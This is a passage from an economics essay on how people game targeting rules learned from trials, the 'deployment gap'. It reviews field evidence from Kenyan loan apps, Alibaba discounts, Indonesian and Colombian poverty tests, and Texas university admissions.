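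### When people game the data before the rule exists

Both experiments rely on the assumption that people behaved naturally before the reward was introduced. That assumption is safest in Munro's survey, where the first respondents had no reason to expect that a correct answer would ever earn them anything.

The assumption is less secure in Kenya. Control weeks removed the app's incentives, but not those from other firms. Björkegren and colleagues cite an estimate that 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan at the time. They also cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which the hope of getting a larger digital loan was among the top five reasons people gave for saving in their mobile accounts. Some participants may therefore have already been changing how they used their phones to get loans before they installed the app.

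A trial can have the same problem, and the result is easy to misread. In the coaching example, suppose another programme already requires the numeracy certificate, and the 30 per cent of job-seekers who are willing to copy the answers did so before the trial began. In the trial, 70 per cent then hold certificates, and coaching helps holders by an average of 1.3 months. The predicted value of a rule that coaches holders is 5.3 months, and the rule achieves exactly this value because nobody is left to start copying. The deployment gap is zero, yet the rule harms the same people as before. A small gap can mean that a rule is hard to game, or that people started gaming it before the planner collected any data.

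Björkegren and colleagues extend their estimator to cases where a rule is already in use, by varying that rule's weights. Suppose the current rule pays 0.35 cents per text, and two people each send 40 texts a week. The first finds gaming as hard as the average participant in the experiment, and would send 30 texts anyway but sends 10 more for the money. The second finds gaming twice as easy, and would send 20 anyway but sends 20 more for the money. The current data can't distinguish them. If the planner doubles the payment, the first person sends 50 texts and the second sends 60. Extending the line through each person's two totals back to a payment of zero gives the 30 and 20 texts they would send without the payment.

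This works only if people's responses are linear down to zero, where the planner has no observations, so the estimates are more sensitive to model errors than those from control weeks. A firm also can't vary the weights of a working rule very far without making bad decisions, so it may need more data for a precise estimate.

Many planners see each applicant only once, which makes the problem harder. To simulate this, Björkegren and colleagues repeatedly drew one random week per participant and re-estimated the costs. The average estimates across all draws had a correlation of 0.9987 with those from the full data. But that average uses far more data than one observation per person. Estimates of who finds gaming easy could be very imprecise in a single draw. The estimated effect of technical skill had a standard deviation of 0.98 across draws, about twelve times the size of the full-sample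 estimate.

### Measuring the deployment gap directly

The Kenyan comparison of secret and disclosed rules would also work for a real treatment. A planner could apply the same trial-learned rule to two similar groups and announce it to only one. If the other group didn't guess the rule, the difference between the groups' average outcomes would be the deployment gap. The planner wouldn't need to know anyone's manipulation costs or individual treatment effect.

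This would be a modest experiment for the employment agency. If months in work have a standard deviation of 3, a gap of −0.3 months would be twice its standard error with about 800 job-seekers in each group. The agency would need more people if it had to assign whole towns to prevent news of the rule from spreading or applicants in the two groups from competing for the same places. It would also have to wait long enough for people to learn how to get a certificate. In Kenya, giving people time to learn would have meant keeping one rule in place for months instead of changing it every week.

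Such a comparison would measure the gap for only one rule, so the agency would still have to try other rules to find out whether any did better.

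## Field evidence: rules run by companies and governments

The full rules in the Kenyan experiment paid people at most about $10 a week. Rules run by companies and governments can decide who gets health insurance or a university place, and can stay in force for years. Four studies measured how people responded to rules of this kind: a discount on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba, anti-poverty programmes in Indonesia and Colombia, and university admissions in Texas. None of them compares a learned rule's value as predicted by a trial with its value once people knew about the rule, so they are better evidence of how many people respond, and how, than of the size of the deployment gap.

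### Shoppers who learned from a discount

Alibaba's promotion resembles the stylised coupon example. Between 12 March and 11 April 2016, the company offered discounts to a random selection of customers who had left products untouched in their carts for more than 24 hours. The discounts applied to those products (Greenbaum, 2019, *Olin study*). The experiment involved more than 100 million customers and 11,000 retailers. *The Long-term and Spillover Effects of Price Promotions on Retailing Platforms*, by Zhang, Dai, Dong and colleagues, reports that the promotion doubled sales of the promoted products on the day of the offer.

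*Online Coupons Work in the Moment*, UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the working paper, gives figures for a million users. The median discount was 13 per cent, and customers who received one were 116 per cent more likely to buy. At those figures, the promotion raised a seller's profit on the day only if the seller's usual margin was above about 24 per cent of the price. Below that, discounts to people who would have bought anyway cost more than the profit from the extra sales. If more of those people start leaving items in their carts, the discount's average effect falls and the seller needs a higher margin. If the discount made people only 50 per cent more likely to buy, the seller would need a margin of 39 per cent.

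People who received an offer could work out that leaving something in the cart might bring another. Over the following month, they put 0.41 per cent more of the products they viewed into their carts than the comparison group did, and paid 0.02 per cent less for the same products. They also viewed 0.53 per cent more products, which is good for sellers.

These are small responses. A third of the recipients never saw the offer, but even if the whole increase in cart use came from the others, their use rose by only about 0.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues say only that customers were "possibly" hoping for more discounts. Customers who put products in their carts didn't necessarily leave them there for a day, and people who browse more might use their carts more for other reasons. However, the experiment measured what people did after a month of offers, and a permanent promotion that everyone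 knew about could well produce a larger response.

Customers also changed their behaviour towards sellers who had never offered them a promotion. One seller's rule can therefore alter the covariates that other sellers observe, and a seller who calculated only its own deployment gap would miss the resulting loss to the others. Alibaba had more reason to care about that loss because it runs the whole platform. Greenbaum writes that the results persuaded the company to end the promotion, but UCLA Anderson Review reports that it decided not to expand the programme aggressively and began to consider non-monetary incentives.

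The published figures don't show whether later discounts were less well targeted, because they don't include how many of the people who started leaving items in their carts would have paid full price.

### Hiding a television and not buying one

Most households in Indonesia pay no income tax, so the government has no reliable record of who is poor. It relies on a proxy-means test, which predicts a household's income from its members, housing and possessions. Households with low predicted incomes can get cash transfers, health insurance and other help. The government keeps the formula secret, but households can tell from the interviewer's questions which possessions might count.

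Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, built an experiment into the 2015 round of interviews, which covered 25 million households:

1. In each of the country's 34 provinces, chance decided whether the questionnaire asked about flat-screen televisions or about the number of rooms.
2. Chance also decided whether it asked about SIM cards for mobile phones or about modern toilets.
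3. In March 2016 and March 2017, a separate national survey asked about 300,000 households what they owned. The government doesn't use this survey to choose beneficiaries.
4. The researchers obtained television sales from a market research firm and counts of active SIM cards from phone companies, neither of which depends on what households report.

About six months after the interviews, households in the provinces with the television question were 15 per cent less likely to report owning a flat-screen television. The difference was 1.7 percentage points, in a country where about 11 per cent of households reported owning one. A year later it had disappeared.

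Television sales did not fall. Households would have had to buy 61 per cent fewer televisions to reduce ownership by 15 per cent in six months, but the sales data rule out a fall of more than about 4 per cent. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that at least 96 per cent of the decline came from changes in what people reported.

The fall in reported televisions is reasonably well established, but it depends somewhat on the analysis. After a correction for having tested four questions, the fall is statistically significant only when the analysis controls for earlier differences between districts.

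The other three questions produced no detectable change in reports. To see why, Banerjee and colleagues re-estimated the government's formula with each item added and calculated how much a false answer would have helped an owner.

| Question | Easy to hide from an interviewer? | Gain in the chance of benefits from a false answer | Reported ownership in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-screen television | Yes | 12 percentage points for many owners | Fell by 15% |
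| SIM cards | Yes | 3.5 to 7 points | No detectable change |
| Number of rooms | No | 3.5 to 7 points | No detectable change |
| Modern toilet | No | 3.5 to 7 points | No detectable change |

Televisions were the only item that was both easy and very useful to hide. This fits the theory, in which people respond if they gain more than they lose by manipulating, though Banerjee and colleagues call their explanation speculative. Households couldn't have known the exact gains, but they may have guessed that a flat-screen television would make them look well off.

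Households could in theory also have gained by actually giving up possessions. For a household that fully understood the test, it would have worked like a tax of about 15 per cent on consumption, and shoppers in other research have reacted to posted sales taxes half that size. But the Indonesian test uses 34 housing characteristics and assets, and nobody outside the government can calculate how much a household loses in benefits by owning a particular television. Banerjee and colleagues contrast this with the window taxes of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain, when owners could see exactly what they would save and boarded up their windows. They suggest that a modern charity's early rule, which gave money to households with thatched roofs, might also have encouraged real changes to homes.

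The experiment couldn't make the allocation of benefits worse, because the government left the added questions out of its final formula. If it had included them, and 1.7 per cent of all households had hidden a television, each raising its chance of benefits by 12 points, then by a rough calculation about 0.2 per cent of households would have gained benefits by hiding one. The true figure could be higher, since people have more reason to hide things in an interview that affects their benefits than in a survey that doesn't. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier studies of misreporting in such interviews, but their experiment didn't measure it.

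### When officials know the formula

Colombia's poverty score ran from 0 for the poorest to 100, and urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied a questionnaire and a computer program to calculate the score, while each municipality did the interviews and entered the answers. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) analyse records from between 1994 and 2003 for about 18 million people in towns and cities.

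At first, many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities conducted unusually many interviews before mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 onwards, far fewer people scored just above 47 than just below it, and the gap grew over the years. Household surveys that did not affect benefits show nothing unusual at 47 in 1993, 1997 or 2003, so neither the formula itself nor the 1999 recession explains the pattern. The version of the paper published in 2011 describes the timing of the interviews as strategic and the later changes to scores as corrupt.

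Much of the evidence suggests that officials, rather than applicants, lowered the scores. In most records, the score matches the answers, so whoever lowered it must usually have changed the answers rather than just the total. In one municipality, the records show interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All have a score of 31, the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data-entry clerk. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 per cent had scores below the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey.

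Manipulation was also greater where the previous election had been closer. A winning margin 18 percentage points narrower was associated with a drop at 47 that was 0.18 standard deviations larger in the six months before the next election. This relationship disappeared outside the campaign season. Municipalities with more community organisations or newspaper readers had slightly smaller drops, but this evidence is weaker because such places may differ in other ways.

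Camacho and Conover explain the change after 1997 with a model of a mayor who wants votes for their party. The mayor can interview more people before an election or lower the scores of people who score too high to qualify. Interviewing more people was the better option while voters thought an interview was enough to qualify. Once voters understood that they needed a low score, and officials knew how to produce one, lowering scores became more attractive. In the model, mayors lower more scores when elections are closer and fewer when they are more likely to be caught.

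This differs from Bong's model, where each applicant decides whether manipulating their own score is worthwhile. An official can change thousands of records with hardly more effort than one, and can choose false answers that put a family well below the line, however far above it they started. Making the score harder for applicants to manipulate would do little to stop this. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that applicants may have cheated too, citing stories of families who hid possessions or borrowed children for the interview.

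They roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. The money involved came to about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. They leave open whether the allocation got worse, and nobody knows the true scores of the 45,000 people recorded at 31. People just above 47 were still poor. Adults with a score of 47 in the 1993 survey had 4.8 years of schooling on average, compared with 2.4 years among people scoring 25 or less and 12.6 years among those scoring 75 or more. Many of the extra beneficiaries may therefore have needed insurance badly if officials mostly helped families just above the line, but the loss could have been much larger if officials chose people for their political loyalty.

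Colombia began a second round of interviews in 2003 with a new questionnaire, a secret formula and limits on interviewing before elections in some municipalities. Keeping the formula secret made it harder to calculate which answers would qualify a family, but Camacho and Conover cite a study that found individuals manipulated the new system too.

Evidence from India suggests that officials can also weaken a rule without falsifying a score. *Targeting with Agents* examines below-poverty-line cards, for which officials can demand bribes. Less eligible households were less likely to hold a card and paid larger bribes to get one, but both tendencies were weak. The cards went to poor households much less reliably than the official criteria required. The paper also argues that adding poverty indicators to a test can make targeting worse, because a statistically more accurate test may be harder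 to enforce. This is a reason to drop a covariate even if applicants can't change it.

### A public rule that was hard to game

In 1998, Texas began guaranteeing students who graduated in the top tenth of their high-school class a place at any of its public universities. A court ruling had ended affirmative action, and the legislature wanted to maintain diversity at the most selective universities, UT-Austin and Texas A&M. Because the rule compared students only with their own classmates, a student outside the top tenth at a strong school might be inside it at a weaker one.

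Cullen, Long and Reback, in *Jockeying for Position*, followed six cohorts of pupils from eighth to tenth grade, three that chose their high schools before the guarantee existed and three that chose afterwards. They used test scores to estimate each pupil's chance of reaching the top tenth at every high school in the district. They held each school's standard at its first-cohort level so that a general change in test scores wouldn't look like a change in where pupils enrolled. They then tested whether pupils with similar abilities and options became more likely to choose schools where they would rank higher.

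The guarantee led few pupils to choose a different school. In the last cohort, 12,675 high-achieving pupils had a choice of nearby schools that could change their chance of reaching the top tenth by at least 20 percentage points. The estimates imply that just over 140 of them, or 1.1 per cent, attended a different school because of the guarantee. Among those who were also likely to apply to one of the two leading universities, the share was 5.2 per cent. Cullen and colleagues regard the estimated response as a lower bound, partly because families know more about a child's chances than researchers can infer from test scores.

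In an earlier version from 2011, Cullen and colleagues estimated that "as many as 25 percent" of pupils with both motive and opportunity responded. The estimates may differ because they use different denominators. In the later version, the number of pupils who changed schools is also about a quarter of the number who would have applied to a leading university and been rejected. Cullen and colleagues caution against treating that as a response rate, because pupils choosing a high school don't yet know whether a university would reject them.

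The few who responded made a considerable change, going to schools where the standard for the top tenth was 19 percentile points lower and the poverty rate 22 points higher. Most often, they stayed at the neighbourhood school with their existing classmates instead of moving to a more competitive one. Switching later was often pointless, because schools typically required new students to attend for some time before they could count towards the top tenth.

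The guarantee was valuable to some pupils. Cullen and colleagues cite research in which white men who narrowly gained admission to a leading state university earned 20 per cent more, ten to fifteen years after high school, than those who narrowly missed it. But most pupils in a position to respond expected to get in anyway. Likely applicants with a suitable alternative school had only about a 20 per cent chance of rejection without the guarantee. About four fifths of them would have been admitted regardless, so moving to a weaker school would have gained them nothing.

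Texas is the only one of the four cases with an estimate of who lost places. The top tenth of a class has a fixed size, so one pupil's arrival can push another out. About 20 per cent of the white pupils who changed schools displaced a black or Hispanic pupil. Black and Hispanic pupils changed schools at higher rates, but on average they didn't displace white pupils, mostly because they also moved to schools with few white pupils near the top. These moves therefore made the group with guaranteed places slightly whiter, which worked against the purpose of the rule. Cullen and colleagues consider the overall effect negligible because so few pupils were involved.

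The response could weaken or strengthen over time. As stronger pupils move to weaker schools, the standard for the top tenth rises there and the move becomes less useful, much as an equilibrium threshold rises with applicants' scores. House prices in those schools' districts may also rise. But the guarantee became more valuable as automatic admissions grew to take more than 80 per cent of UT-Austin's places, leaving little room for anyone else. The study misses families who moved before eighth grade, and later cohorts had more time to plan such a move.

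### Comparing the conditions

The sizes of these responses aren't directly comparable, because each study divides by a different group.

| Rule | What people knew | Main response | What was at stake | Size of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba discount | What they could infer from an offer | Put more products in the cart | About 13% off a product | 0.41% more of viewed products put in the cart |
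| Indonesian benefits | The questions but not the formula | Report fewer televisions | Cash transfers and health insurance | 15% fewer reported televisions, for less than two years |
| Colombian benefits | Officials had the formula from 1997 | Enter false answers | Insurance for families, votes for mayors | Roughly 3 million scores changed |
| Texas admissions | The whole rule | Attend a weaker high school | A guaranteed university place | At least 5% of pupils with motive and opportunity |

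The best evidence that it matters how hard a rule is to manipulate comes from Indonesia. When households there were asked about televisions, they changed what they reported, which was easy, but the same households did not change what they bought, which would have meant going without a television. Comparisons between places such as Texas and Colombia are much less reliable because the places differ in many other ways.

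Colombia provides the clearest evidence that knowing the rule matters, because the cutoff stayed at 47 but the bunching appeared only after officials received the formula. Voters were also learning around the same time that they needed a low score, which may explain part of the bunching. Alibaba's customers responded after receiving only an offer, so a planner can't assume that people won't notice an unpublished rule. In Texas, everyone could know the full rule, but few people responded because doing so meant spending years at a different school.

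High stakes produce a large response only when people have a practical way to respond. A university place is worth far more than a discount on shoes, but most Texan pupils either had no suitable school nearby or had little need for the guarantee. In Colombia, officials had the easiest way to respond, and their reward was votes. A planner who considered only what insurance was worth to applicants would have missed the officials' motive.

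The remedy also depends on the kind of response. A government can check for a hidden television by sending someone to look, or by using records that the household doesn't control. Checks on applicants are much less useful when the official who enters the data falsifies it, so Colombia needed independent monitoring of its municipalities. Neither kind of check would have found anything wrong in Texas, where pupils did attend the schools they named and did rank in the top tenth. Schools could only make switching less attractive, as they did with waiting periods for new arrivals.

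The Texan response falls somewhere between pure gaming and improvement. Moving to a weaker school raises a pupil's rank without making the pupil any more able, as in gaming. But it also changes the pupil's teachers and classmates, which may affect how well the pupil does at university. The new classmates may benefit from having a stronger pupil among them. An evaluation that counted only who got into university would leave out these effects.

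### From the response to the deployment gap

The deployment gap depends on how many people respond and on how much treatment helps those who get in and anyone they displace. The field studies give some idea of how many respond, but they contain very little about how much either group benefits from treatment. Even the Texan estimates show the race of displaced pupils, not how much they would have gained from a place.

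In Colombia, manipulated scores could have made the total benefit of insurance lower or higher than predicted, depending on whether the people who gained insurance this way displaced eligible people. Suppose that nine million people should have qualified and that three million others got insurance because officials lowered their scores. Suppose also that insurance helped each of these others half as much as it helped someone who should have qualified. If they displaced three million eligible people, the total benefit would be 17 per cent lower than predicted. If the government paid for three million additional places instead, the total would be 17 per cent higher, before subtracting the extra spending. Camacho and Conover's data can't determine which happened.

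None of the four rules was learned from a randomised trial in the sense of Kitagawa and Tetenov or Munro. The Indonesian and Colombian scores measure poverty, not how much a household would gain from help. The Texas legislature chose the top tenth to make access to universities more equal. Alibaba had a randomised trial, but it tested whether a discount worked on customers with items in their carts, whom the company had already decided to target.

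Alibaba was still close to being able to measure a gap. It could have run a second randomised round a few months later, again offering discounts to only some customers with items in their carts. If the discount increased purchases less among customers who had received one in the first round than among those who hadn't, that would suggest earlier recipients had started leaving items in their carts that they intended to buy anyway. The company would also need to count how many more of the earlier recipients became eligible, because its spending on discounts can grow even if the effect per customer stays constant.

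Governments often lack a trial and estimate a programme's effect by comparing people just below a cutoff with people just above it, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. Manipulation undermines that method too. After 1997, the Colombians who scored just below 47 included people whom officials had moved there, perhaps because of their political connections, so any difference in health between the two groups might not have come from the insurance. Camacho and Conover report that ignoring this can change the estimated effect of the insurance on newborn babies' health. A planner who used data from the rule's own operation to correct it would then be relying on wrong estimates.
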